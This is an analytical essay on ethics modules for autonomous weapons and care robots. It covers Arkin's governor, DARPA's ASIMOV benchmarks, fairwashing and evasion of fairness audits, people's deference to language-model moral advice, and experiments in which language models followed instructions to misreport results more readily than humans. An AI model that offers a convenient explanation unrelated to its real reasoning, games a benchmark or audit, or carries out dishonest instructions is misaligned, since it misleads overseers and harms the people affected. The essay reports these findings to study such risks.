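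The scenario re-created a real event from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor's decision matched the one people had already made, so the scenario is no evidence that a robot would do better than they did.

In another scenario, the drone found a convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release positions that would damage either building and chose one that spared both. The bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi. The governor allowed the strike because the target was important enough on the scale to justify limited civilian deaths, so the quality of the decision depended on the scale.

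The test of the responsibility advisor was more modest. One of the experimenters pretended to be a naive user and tried to start two missions, the cemetery mission and one taken from a video in which an Apache helicopter crew kills two men, wounds a third and is told to kill the wounded man. The advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. The important question is whether soldiers who read such warnings break the laws of war less often, and Arkin and colleagues said that their experiments on this were still going on.

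The drone scenarios also left out the hardest part of the job, identifying targets. The simulated aircraft had already identified its targets correctly when the governor was applied. Arkin's group called it a major assumption that machines would eventually identify targets accurately despite the fog of war. They describe the research as proof of concept only and say it would not necessarily produce constraints that fully capture battlefield requirements. Arkin's final report lists videos of simulated missions but no field trial of an armed robot.

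### The case for weapons that follow rules

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin hypothesizes that intelligent robots can behave "more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". The human standard he compares them with is low. Soldiers have slaughtered civilians for millennia, and he is pessimistic about reforming them. Robots also lack the fear, anger and exhaustion that make atrocities more likely.

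A robot also has no need to protect itself. Human soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, but designers could program a robot to put civilian lives above its own survival. Arkin and colleagues think a human soldier could not easily do the same. They concede that nobody can guarantee an army would build its robots this way.

Critics could reply that emotions also restrain soldiers, and that pity has presumably saved some civilians whom the rules would have allowed an army to kill. Arkin seems to have partly agreed. His project also produced a computational model of guilt, which changed a simulated robot's later behaviour.

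Evidence that robots break the laws of war more often than soldiers in comparable situations would refute Arkin. A list of ways a robot could go wrong isn't enough, because soldiers go wrong too. The simulations don't compare how often robots and soldiers break these laws, so they don't support him either.

Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis go further than Arkin in *The Future of War* (2019). They argue that once autonomous weapons are sophisticated enough, ethical ones should replace both human combatants and all other autonomous weapons. They call a weapon ethical if it follows the laws of war and the rules of engagement. They want states to ban autonomous weapons without moral programming and encourage the development of weapons that have it.

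The argument against human soldiers has two parts. Arkin argues that stress and tiredness lead to bad shooting and war crimes. Joseph Nadeau claimed that people can reason logically only in very limited situations and tend to invent reasons for their actions afterwards. If Nadeau is right, the same limits presumably apply to the people who write a robot's rules, although they have more time than a soldier under fire and colleagues who can check their work.

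Umbrello and colleagues also discuss the worry that cheap, expendable robots would make states quicker to go to war. They reply that autonomous weapons might deter attacks, giving the example of a state that threatens to use a swarm of them to "poison your streams, set fire to your farms" and assassinate the enemy's leaders. This example conflicts with their main argument, which depends on weapons that obey the laws of war, because such weapons would not carry out most of those orders.

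They say openly that they are arguing that such weapons would be desirable and leaving aside whether they are feasible. Philosophers are entitled to do that, but they also conclude that people should resist a blanket ban, which is policy advice about weapons that don't exist yet. A reader could easily accept the advice and forget that it assumes the weapons are feasible.

### The legitimation charge

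William Fleischman's phrase "ethical smoke-screen" sums up the charge against ethics modules for weapons. The political theorist Elke Schwarz titled her chapter on algorithmic ethics for autonomous weapons "Engineering Moral Failure?". Bächle and Bareis (2025), who edited the book it appears in, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, argue more generally that debates about the ethics of these weapons help to create the public's idea of what the weapons are. If they are right, arguing about which rules a robot soldier should follow may make robot soldiers seem inevitable before anyone has built a fully autonomous one.

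Legitimation isn't always wrong. If a governor really does make a weapon safer, the weapon deserves some of the acceptance it gains. The charge is that the acceptance is undeserved, and it needs three premises:

1. People credit a weapon with restraint because it has an ethics module.
2. This credit lowers their resistance to deploying the weapon.
3. In use, the restraint is weaker than they think, or someone can switch it off.

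These are all empirical claims. If they are all true, the module helps bring into service a weapon that people would have resisted more strongly if they had known how it would behave. This could happen without its inventor meaning to deceive anyone. Arkin published the limits of his system along with the system, but a general or a salesman could still leave them out when describing it.

A critic who argues that the module does harm overall also has to compare deployment with what would have happened otherwise. Arkin and colleagues thought robots would eventually attack targets on their own. If armies were going to deploy the same weapons without the module, public resistance would have made no difference, and even a weak module might save lives. But if resistance could have led to a ban or a long delay, the module could do great harm by making the weapons seem restrained and so weakening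 that resistance.

Experiments can test how readily people give such credit. The argument of Umbrello and colleagues shows that the idea of ethical weapons can be used to oppose a ban, but not that it has changed any government's mind.

A good record in civilian robots might also make weapons easier to accept. Arkin told Robohub that he believed his framework could apply to service robots because he had tried to make it general. If a version of it worked well in care homes for ten years, that record would be a strong selling point for the military version, even though a care robot never has to tell a fighter from a civilian.

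There is better evidence that the restraint could be weaker than it sounds. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, reports roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that a drone's sensors might detect that something is human but "could not tell us much else". Better sensors may weaken this objection, but a sharper picture of a man with a rifle doesn't settle whether he is a fighter, a guard or a farmer. Arkin's governor depends on someone else solving that problem. It also has a documented override and an importance setting that an officer can raise. These facts concern a prototype and a design, and a finished weapon could be better or worse.

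Bellaby himself worries about a different false belief. A weapon that relies on complex machine learning seems to make its own decisions, which creates the illusion that its operators are not responsible for the harm it does. He argues that although they can't control or predict its individual decisions, they remain responsible because it can act only within the program that people gave it. Arkin's advisor counters the illusion by making the operator sign for the mission, but it could also shift blame onto a junior officer who ticked boxes about rules that other people wrote. Arkin and colleagues try to prevent this by also holding the people who wrote and translated the rules responsible.

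The legitimation charge fails if, under battlefield conditions, the weapon identifies people correctly and holds its fire about as often as its supporters led everyone to expect. The restraint must also last, so that no officer, software update or foreign buyer can quietly remove it. People who accepted the weapon because of its governor would then have been right about how it would behave. They might still object for other reasons. Peter Asaro, for instance, argues that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start, and 69% of the participants in Arkin's own survey thought so too. A perfectly restrained weapon might have that effect more than any other.

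### DARPA's attempt to measure military ethics

The charge depends on how restrained a weapon really is, so a good test of restraint could help to settle it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, is trying to develop one. In its call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks researchers to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. The programme focuses on autonomous weapons but does not build them or write their algorithms.

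ASIMOV bases its Autonomy Readiness Level on the Technology Readiness Level, a widely used scale for how mature a technology is. Contractors must break down each of the Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into measurable behaviour and build a simulator that generates scenarios of increasing difficulty. DARPA first judges a benchmark by how many situations it covers and how much small changes in a scenario affect the score. In an optional second phase, contractors must simplify the benchmark while keeping 90% of the coverage.

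ASIMOV measures "military operational values", the principles that guide military personnel during operations. DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the work. An army can reasonably want this, but a system could score well on adherence by faithfully carrying out a cruel intention, unless the legal and ethical measures detect the problem. An advisory group on ethics, law and society is supposed to contribute views from outside the military.

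In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's contract was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The University of New South Wales shares its contract with Arizona State, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). DARPA planned a 24-month programme, so contracts from late 2024 would expire around the end of 2026 if both phases went ahead.

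DARPA expects this work to affect acceptance. In its call for bids, it notes that technical standards often come before wide use, as they did for Bluetooth and mobile phones, and asserts that quantitative standards would be "critical to wider acceptance of autonomy in both defense and civil applications". In a press release, Duality AI, a simulation company on CoVar's team, presented its part as a contribution to more ethical AI at "a time of justifiable apprehension" about the technology. A funder and a contractor thus both connect ethics research with public confidence in autonomous systems, though this doesn't prove that the research will produce such confidence or that the confidence would be misplaced.

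Two papers from ASIMOV contractors and their partners suggest what the measurements might look like, though they may not represent the whole programme. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), of the University of New South Wales, consider how a simulator should weigh ethical attributes such as casualties and risk to troops when no human has time to judge each case. A commander would approve the measures beforehand and choose from a few options afterwards. The paper assumes that good ethical measures already exist.

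Akay and colleagues propose to calculate the weights from the simulation results. They reason that an attribute whose value hardly varies carries little information, so if casualties stay high in every scenario, they should count for less. This method can give casualties far too little weight. If one plan always kills about 100 civilians and another always kills about 10, casualties would count for little because they hardly vary under either plan, even though the difference in casualties is the best reason for choosing between the plans.

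The paper's first formula doesn't follow this reasoning either. Akay and colleagues write that an attribute with similar variance under every plan should not have a high weight, but the formula gives such an attribute more weight. It takes each plan's share p of an attribute's total variance and weights the attribute by its entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is highest when the shares are equal. With two plans, an attribute whose variance splits 50–50 has an entropy of 1, and one whose variance splits 95–5 has an entropy of about 0.29. If these are the only two attributes, the evenly split one gets 78% of the weight. A commander who saw only the final ranking of options would be unlikely to notice any of this.

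The other paper, *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), is closer to a working test. Several Kitware researchers co-wrote it, and it uses the same five principles and readiness levels as ASIMOV. It divides the principles into 135 things that a simulator can observe, and tries the framework on a simulated quadrotor that searches an area and reports assets such as a mobile radar. The quadrotor doesn't attack anything, so the demonstration doesn't include a decision to kill.

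REBAR gives each test an "ethical difficulty" of up to 100. In the example for detecting vehicles, the difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. An altitude of 500 metres rates 10 and one of 6,000 metres rates 100. The test gets the lowest of these ratings, so flying low through thick fog is rated no more difficult than flying low in clear air. This caution is commendable, but the example measures how hard it is to see a vehicle, not how hard it is to decide what to do about it. DARPA had asked for tests of how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects. Diller and colleagues can also vary the number of bystanders, and can replace the drone's camera with perfect information to test its reasoning separately.

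A system can raise its score by failing an easy test, as the scoring method's own worked example shows. A system faces three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest difficulty among the tests it passes. In the first run it passes all three and scores 30. In the second run it fails the easiest test and scores 50. Its average is therefore 40, whereas a system that passed everything both times would average only 30. A separate confidence figure reveals the failure by falling from 100% to about 83%. Anyone who reads both numbers will understand what happened, but an advertisement may print only the score.

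Diller and colleagues also differ from Arkin on overrides. Arkin thought it might be wise to leave out any means of overriding a prohibition, while they complain that existing guardrails often block unsafe behaviour without giving the user an override or an explanation. They would rather measure how a system performs and let the user decide where to use it, which leaves more of the restraint to the user.

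Outside criticism aimed specifically at ASIMOV is hard to find, but the programme's own manager, T. J. Klausutis, has said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, cites earlier work suggesting that single question-and-answer tests miss risks that emerge over a longer interaction. This objection applies less to REBAR because it runs whole simulated missions, though testers usually have to think of a danger before a simulator can include it.

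DARPA has promised to make the work public and intends to open the eventual tools to the world for testing. Outsiders could then check a manufacturer's claim that its weapon is ethically ready, which they couldn't do with Arkin's unfinished experiments on soldiers. But the manufacturer could tune its weapon to the published scenarios, as it could with the ethical Turing test.

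## Whether moral explanations win over operators and the public

A readiness score might persuade the officials who buy a weapon, but the person operating it is more likely to see an explanation of what it is about to do. Cave and colleagues warned that such explanations could win acceptance for harmful machines, but they gave no evidence that anyone had used them that way. They were also writing before there were language models that could write a fluent moral argument about almost anything.

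For a moral explanation to win support for a harmful system, the system's owner must be able to supply a respectable one that has little to do with how the system really decides, and people must go along with it. There is good evidence that owners can supply such explanations. The evidence that people would go along with them is weaker and comes mostly from online volunteers with little at stake.

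### Relying on a machine's reasons

Cave and colleagues want machines to explain themselves. People give and ask for moral reasons to challenge each other, change their minds or demand an apology, and a machine that can't do this fits badly into human morality. But Cave and colleagues say a machine's explanations must at least partly reflect its actual reasoning, or they are only "just-so" stories.

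The harder it is for people to check a system's results, the more they need its explanations. If a medical system only recommends patients for one cancer treatment, doctors can count how many die and how many are treated unnecessarily. If it manages every treatment decision in a hospital, it has to decide which groups of patients come first, and death rates alone can't show whether it chose rightly. Cave and colleagues conclude that trust in the hospital system would depend partly on the reasons it gives. But people would then be relying on a machine's reasons in the cases where they have the fewest other ways to catch a bad decision.

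People might also get worse at judging the reasons. Cave and colleagues borrow the "automation paradox" from the writer Tim Harford. An automatic system hides its users' incompetence, lets competent users get out of practice, and then tends to fail in unusual situations that demand the most skill. Harford's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed after its pilots responded poorly to a stall. Similarly, staff who work with a care robot may never learn when to press a patient to take medicine. If they also come to think of the robot as responsible for its decisions, they may feel "off the hook". In the worst case, Cave and colleagues write, people would go so long without using their moral faculties that they wouldn't know what it meant for the machines to fail.

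The comparison with pilots is an analogy, not a finding. Pilots get out of practice because the autopilot does most of the flying, but a nurse whose robot handles the medicine still has to deal with relatives, colleagues and her own children. Even so, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt, who defend military AI and oppose a ban on autonomous weapons in *Taming the Killer Robot*, call it reasonable to worry that such weapons could erode soldiers' moral skills and serve as scapegoats for human errors.

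### An explanation that doesn't explain the decision

Many explanations of machine decisions are post hoc, meaning a separate method analyzes the finished model and describes what it seems to be doing. Different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, so whoever supplies the explanation can choose a convenient one.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that prefers to lend to one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group. Instead, it tells her that she would have got it if her income were twice as high.

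The second explanation may even be true, since a high enough income might outweigh the bank's prejudice, so the bank can mislead her without lying. Similarly, a care robot might keep a patient in bed partly because she could fall and partly because the night shift is short of staff, but mention only the risk of falling. That explanation would be true and respectable, but it would leave out the reason her family would have objected to.

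### Fairwashing

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) measured how well this kind of deception can work. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a machine-learning model respects some ethical values. In their scenario, a group of people complain that a company's model treated them unfairly. The company keeps the model but shows them a short list of if-then rules that gives mostly the same answers as the model and looks fairer.

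Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that make this quantity small:

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λK

The error is the share of people for whom the rule list and the model disagree. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups, such as men and women, get a positive prediction. K is the number of rules, and λ is a small penalty that keeps the list short. β runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much looking fair matters compared with imitating the model.

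For example, suppose one list differs from the model on 5% of people and has an unfairness of 0.13, while another list of the same length differs on 9% and has an unfairness of 0.06. The length penalty is the same for both, so we can leave it out. When β is 0.1, the more accurate list scores better, with 0.058 against 0.087 (lower is better). When β is 0.5, the fairer-looking list scores better, with 0.075 against 0.090.

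The deception comes from fitting the rules to an unfair model's answers and presenting them as an explanation of that model. The company could use the same kind of rules honestly if it fitted them to real outcomes and made its decisions with them, and it would then have a fairer and more readable system.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried the program on two random forests, models that combine many decision trees. One predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other predicted whether an offender in Florida would reoffend within two years. They considered only rule lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, and picked the one with the highest fidelity, which is the proportion of complainants for whom the list and the model gave the same prediction.

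| | Income model (men and women) | Reoffending model (race) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 0.908 | 0.748 |

An auditing tool then ranked attributes by how much they influenced predictions. Gender ranked second in the income model but last in its rule list. Race ranked fifth in the reoffending model but thirteenth in its rule list.

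The income result is a good imitation. The reoffending result is much less convincing, because the rules gave the wrong answer for about a quarter of the complainants. Any of them could have pointed out that the rules didn't match what had happened to them.

People who complain alone are easier to mislead. For each of 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected, the program looked for a rule list that agreed with the model about her and treated men and women with similar records as equally as possible. With β at 0.9, it found a perfectly fair list for every woman. A list that rejected everybody would meet both conditions, so this is less impressive than it sounds. But a woman who saw only the explanation of her own case could not tell whether her list did that.

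The 2019 experiments suggested that a rule list would fit new people slightly worse than the group it was made for, which might have exposed the deception. But in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that these explanations could also fit later decisions about other people, and that the attack could transfer from one model to another. They concluded that the deception would be difficult to detect in practice.

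These experiments measured how good a cover story can be, but no people were shown the rule lists, so we don't know whether a complainant or a judge would believe them.

### Can an auditor detect it?

More recent work deals mainly with a cruder trick, in which a company shows the auditor a fair model and uses an unfair one on the public. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since rewritten) that an auditor can't detect this by questioning only an interface the company controls, because the company can always give answers that pass the test, however many questions the auditor asks.

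One proposed remedy is a second source of data that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources needn't match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often they would disagree if the company were honest. In a test on census data, the auditor inferred gender from names with 94.2% accuracy. An honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, while one that had altered 10% of the relevant answers would produce about 19. The method caught manipulation 70% of the time when the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons.

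The auditor has to get the error rate from an independent source, because a company that supplies it can exaggerate the normal amount of disagreement to hide its manipulation. Secrecy can also help the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies auditors who already know something about the right answers. According to the summary by Verma, Manisha and Gujar in *Fairness Auditing* (2026), this knowledge can limit manipulation under certain conditions if the auditor keeps it private, but the audit is vulnerable if the knowledge is public.

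Verma and colleagues also calculate how much a company could widen the gap between two groups after passing an audit, if it changed only decisions the auditor hadn't checked. If there are N decisions the company could change to widen the gap, the auditor can check B decisions, and the larger group has size s, the company can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s, or zero if B is larger than N.

Suppose the company accepts 300 people from one group of 500 and 250 from another group of 500, a gap of 10 percentage points. To make the gap as wide as possible, it would accept the other 200 people in the favoured group and reject the 250 it had accepted from the other group, which is 450 changes. If the auditor checks 100 of these decisions, the company can still widen the gap by 350/500, or 70 points. If the auditor checks 300, the company can widen the gap by 30 points.

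The calculation assumes that the company can change any decision without affecting the others. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers, the gap widened less than calculated, and larger audits reduced the room for manipulation but did not eliminate it.

An ethics module for a weapon would be harder to check than a lending model. Thousands of people see a bank's decisions, but an army usually controls the records of its own missions, so an outside auditor may have no independent source. Checking is even harder for the operator, who sees one decision and one explanation and may have only a few seconds to compare them.

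### People rate machine advice highly

People often like the moral explanations that language models write. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked a representative sample of 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. They rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than those written by people.

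The human answers were not very strong competition, since they came from university undergraduates, and there were only ten pairs. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the style of the answers. That would do little to reassure an operator, because a harmful system can also write in a good style.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) first compared a GPT model's moral explanations with those of ordinary participants, and evaluators slightly preferred the model's. They then compared advice from GPT-4o with advice by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on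 50 dilemmas and found GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but not significantly more nuanced. While the paper was still a preprint, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should treat such findings with caution because the questions put to "The Ethicist" are so difficult.

Dillion and colleagues measured whether advice seems good to people reading it at leisure. The raters didn't have to act on the advice, and the model wasn't defending anything harmful. An operator may therefore still refuse to fire, even if they admire how a machine's explanation is written.

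### Do people follow the advice?

Some evidence suggests that machine advice changes people's moral judgements as well as impressing them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, gave participants advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save others. ChatGPT's advice on such questions was inconsistent, but it influenced participants' judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. They also underestimated its influence. Telling people that advice comes from a machine is therefore not enough to protect them.

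Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to find out why people change their minds. They used everyday dilemmas in which a person can act selfishly or help someone else, and ran three studies:

- In the first, they told participants that a piece of advice came from either a language model or a human philosopher. Participants rated the human as more trustworthy, but were equally persuaded by both.
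- In the second, participants dealt with a real language model that the experimenters had set up to give either sensible or inappropriate and rambling advice. Its earlier performance made no difference to how persuasive its later advice was.
- In the third, the model defended its recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, though absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive.

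These results don't quite fit Cave and colleagues' warning. If people defer to a recommendation without reasons, someone could mislead them with a machine that isn't good at moral argument. Requiring a machine to give reasons might even protect people a little, since they might notice that something is wrong if the reason is absurd. But the owner of a harmful system could replace the absurd reason with a sensible one, as the bank did.

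The second study is also evidence against the idea that people come to trust machines because of a good track record, because participants who had just watched the model perform badly were no harder to persuade. Operators who work with one machine for months may become more or less careful than people in a short online experiment.

Arguments can matter more on other subjects. Landes and colleagues cite work by Costello and others in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Those conversations were about factual claims and took several turns. A moral adviser that could answer an operator's objections might be more persuasive than one that offers a single paragraph.

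Presentation may also affect whether people accept an artificial agent's moral advice. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* cites evidence from healthcare that people are more willing to follow an agent's ethical recommendations if it seems intelligent, and that its voice can affect how intelligent it seems. A manufacturer could therefore make people more willing to follow an agent's recommendations by changing its voice, without improving the recommendations.

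### Dishonesty by delegation

Operators give machines instructions as well as take advice from them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied whether people behave more dishonestly when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 to 6 cents for each number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the numbers themselves, while others had a machine report them.

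In the first study, with 597 participants, those who used a machine had to do so. In the second, with 801, they could choose, and about half did. The results were nearly the same in both studies:

| How participants reported the rolls | Proportion who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
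| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain this by how wrong cheating feels to the person doing it. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to tell the machine to report a 2 as a 6. With the dial, a person can ask for profit without explicitly telling the machine to misreport anything.

In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. In the die-roll game, they were no more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask humans. In a tax game they were only slightly more likely to, intending machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans 85.0%. The agents' compliance differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money, and language models complied about 60 to 95%.

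Köbis and colleagues also tried adding ethical instructions to the models. A general reminder about fairness and integrity usually did too little. The most effective instruction was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. The newest of the four models they tested dates from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

These experiments didn't involve moral explanations, and participants in the die-roll game could earn at most 60 cents. They still bear on how to design controls for operators, and they give some support to Arkin's responsibility advisor, which shows explicit rules to the person who accepts responsibility. A machine that follows the commander's intent would be more like the dial, because the commander could ask for a result without specifying how to get it. The difference between human and machine agents also suggests that an army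 that replaced soldiers with machines would lose some people who refuse bad orders, and an ethics module would have to refuse those orders instead.

People may not object much when others delegate decisions to a language model. In the experiments in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants delegated about 41% of their decisions to a model when the other side couldn't tell. When people knew that their partner had delegated a decision, they scored 0.53 on an index of prosocial behavior, about the same as the 0.55 they scored when the model had taken over at random.

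### People who don't want the restraint

Some people would rather have a machine without scruples, whereas Cave and colleagues assume in their warning that people have scruples for an explanation to overcome. In another of Köbis and colleagues' experiments, participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

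These were volunteers choosing how to earn a few cents, so their choices don't show what officers want. But Diller and colleagues' complaint about guardrails without an override suggests that an operator who wants results may see an ethics module as an obstacle. Such an operator doesn't need to be persuaded to accept a harmful system, so the module's explanations would be more useful for reassuring others, such as the operator's superiors or the public.

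A company's ethical promises don't always reassure people with something at stake, either. Galliott and colleagues describe how Google's staff objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to build image recognition for military drones. Google gave up the contract and its chief executive published guiding principles for AI, but the discontent continued. The case is only a partial guide to how operators and the public would respond to machine ethics, because published principles are different from a module that can block an attack, and Google's staff knew more about AI than most voters do.

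Surveys offer only indirect evidence. Most participants in Arkin's survey worried that wars would become easier to start, but the results are dated because people answered in the late 2000s, long before they could talk to a language model. The survey also doesn't show whether an ethics module would have changed their minds.

A module could mislead people who are willing to listen by answering only part of their objection. Galliott and colleagues set three conditions for the ethical use of autonomous weapons. The designers must have sound moral goals, the technology must be able to meet those goals, and commanders must follow the laws and doctrines of war when deploying the weapons. A good explanation from the module is mainly evidence about the designers' goals. An operator who found it convincing might wrongly conclude that the sensors work and that the mission is lawful.

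### Testing an ethics module on operators

None of these experiments directly tests whether an ethics module makes operators accept a harmful system. A trial could test this in a simulator with people who already supervise autonomous machines, such as drone crews. The machine would propose a series of actions, and the operator would approve or stop each one. Most actions would be acceptable, but a few would break rules the operator had learned, and the screen would show enough information to identify the violations.

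The experimenters would assign operators at random to four groups, which would see the same proposals with different accompanying messages:

- the proposal and nothing else
- a statement that the ethics module has approved it
- the statement and the module's real reason, for example that the target's importance rating permits this many casualties
- the statement and a respectable reason that played no part in the decision

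The main result would be how often each group approved the harmful proposals. If the bare statement of approval raised that rate, the module's presence alone would be increasing acceptance. Comparing that group with the one that saw the invented reasons would show whether the explanations had any further effect, and Landes and colleagues' results suggest they might not. If operators approved more harmful proposals with the invented reasons than with the real ones, honest explanations would be worth the extra effort.

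Counting approvals of the acceptable proposals would be just as important. A useful module should help operators tell good proposals from bad ones, whereas one that made them approve more of both would only make them less careful.

If 20% of operators approved a given harmful proposal without any message, the trial would need about 290 operators in each of its four groups, or 1,160 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Having each operator judge several harmful proposals would reduce this number, but not proportionally, because an operator who is careless once is likely to be careless again. A version with care staff would be easier to run.

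To test Cave and colleagues' worry about lost moral skills, experimenters would have to let operators use the module for months and then take it away. A separate experiment could show members of the public the same weapon, with the same published error rates, and mention the ethics module to only half of them. If that half were more willing to support deployment, mentioning the module would have increased support in a way that its performance didn't justify.

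People in a simulator know that nobody will die, so they may approve things they would refuse in the field. A dishonest manufacturer could also use the trial's results to learn which kind of explanation works best.

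## How much open publication adds to the risk

A dishonest manufacturer could run its own trial of moral explanations and keep the results secret. If other researchers had already published such a trial, the publication would contribute to the deception only by saving the manufacturer some time and money. This contribution is called counterfactual uplift, meaning how much more a misuser can do with a publication than without it. A paper can describe a dangerous method and provide almost no uplift because everyone able to use the method could already do so. Uplift can be large even for a dull paper if it solves the one problem that was stopping a misuser.

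### When publication helps misusers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) considers whether published AI research helps attackers more than defenders. The answer depends on whether attackers can use the knowledge, whether they would have discovered it anyway, and whether defenders can counter its misuse.

A simple inequality combines these factors. Publication increases successful misuse when

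u(1 − d₁) > i(1 − d₀)

- u is the share of would-be misusers who could use the method if someone published it.
- i is the share who could use it without the publication, because they would work it out or learn it elsewhere.
- d₁ is the share of capable misusers whom defenders would stop if the method were public.
- d₀ is the share of capable misusers whom defenders would stop if it were not.

The difference u − i measures the counterfactual uplift before anyone defends against it.

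For example, suppose 100 people want to turn care robots against their patients. All the numbers here are invented.

| Per 100 would-be misusers (invented numbers) | Method is hard to devise | Method is easy to devise |
|---|---|---|
| Could use it if published (u) | 40 | 40 |
| Could use it if unpublished (i) | 10 | 30 |
| Succeed if published, when defenders stop half (d₁ = 0.5) | 20 | 20 |
| Succeed if unpublished, when defenders stop a tenth (d₀ = 0.1) | 9 | 27 |

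If the method is hard to devise, publication raises the number of successful misusers from 9 to 20. For publication to do no net damage, defenders would have to stop 31 of the 40 capable misusers rather than 20. If the method is easy to devise, publication reduces the number of successful misusers from 27 to 20, even though it gives ten people a method they would otherwise have lacked.

Publication most helps people who have enough skill to use the paper but not enough to work out the method themselves. How much it helps them also depends on how soon the method would have been published anyway. If another laboratory would have published it a year later, withholding the paper delays access by only a year, but that delay is worthwhile if defenders use the time.

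The example assumes that the same 100 people want to misuse the method either way. A paper that gives people the idea could increase their number.

Computer security researchers have long published software flaws, and this often works because the program's maker can send users a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own work. For instance, nobody can send out a fix for people's tendency to defer to moral advice.

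Publication can also be worth some extra misuse. Let N be the number of would-be misusers, H the average harm each successful one does, and B the value of everything else that publication achieves, such as better care robots. Publishing then does more harm than good when

N × H × [u(1 − d₁) − i(1 − d₀)] > B

There seem to be no measurements of these quantities for machine ethics, so the inequality is mainly useful for working out which facts matter.

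### Inversion, legitimation and explanation

Publication adds almost nothing to the risk of inversion, because a programmer who can get an ethical controller running can work out without a paper that changing a sign would reverse it. Withholding Vanderelst and Winfield's aggressive rule would therefore have protected almost nobody. Publishing it at least warned robot makers, which helps only if they act on the warning.

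The hard part of building an inverted robot is predicting what people will do. Unlike the shell-game robot, a robot built to mislead real patients couldn't count on them to obey. It would have to predict who would believe it, for how long, and what would make them suspicious, which requires data about people and a lot of testing.

Most published work on predicting people comes from other fields, so machine ethics currently adds little to it. It could add more if, for example, researchers published records of which arguments had persuaded confused patients to take their medicine. A care robot could use these records to avoid putting undue pressure on patients, but a swindler could use them to manipulate people. They would help the swindler far more than a scoring rule would.

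One example gives some idea of how much work published moral datasets can save. In *CVC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of more than 250,000 moral rules around the "core socialist values" that the Chinese state promotes. They took some of the rules from two datasets, Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus, which they consider Western in outlook. After removing duplicates and using a language model to discard rules that didn't fit the Chinese framework, they kept 11% of one dataset and 34% of the other.

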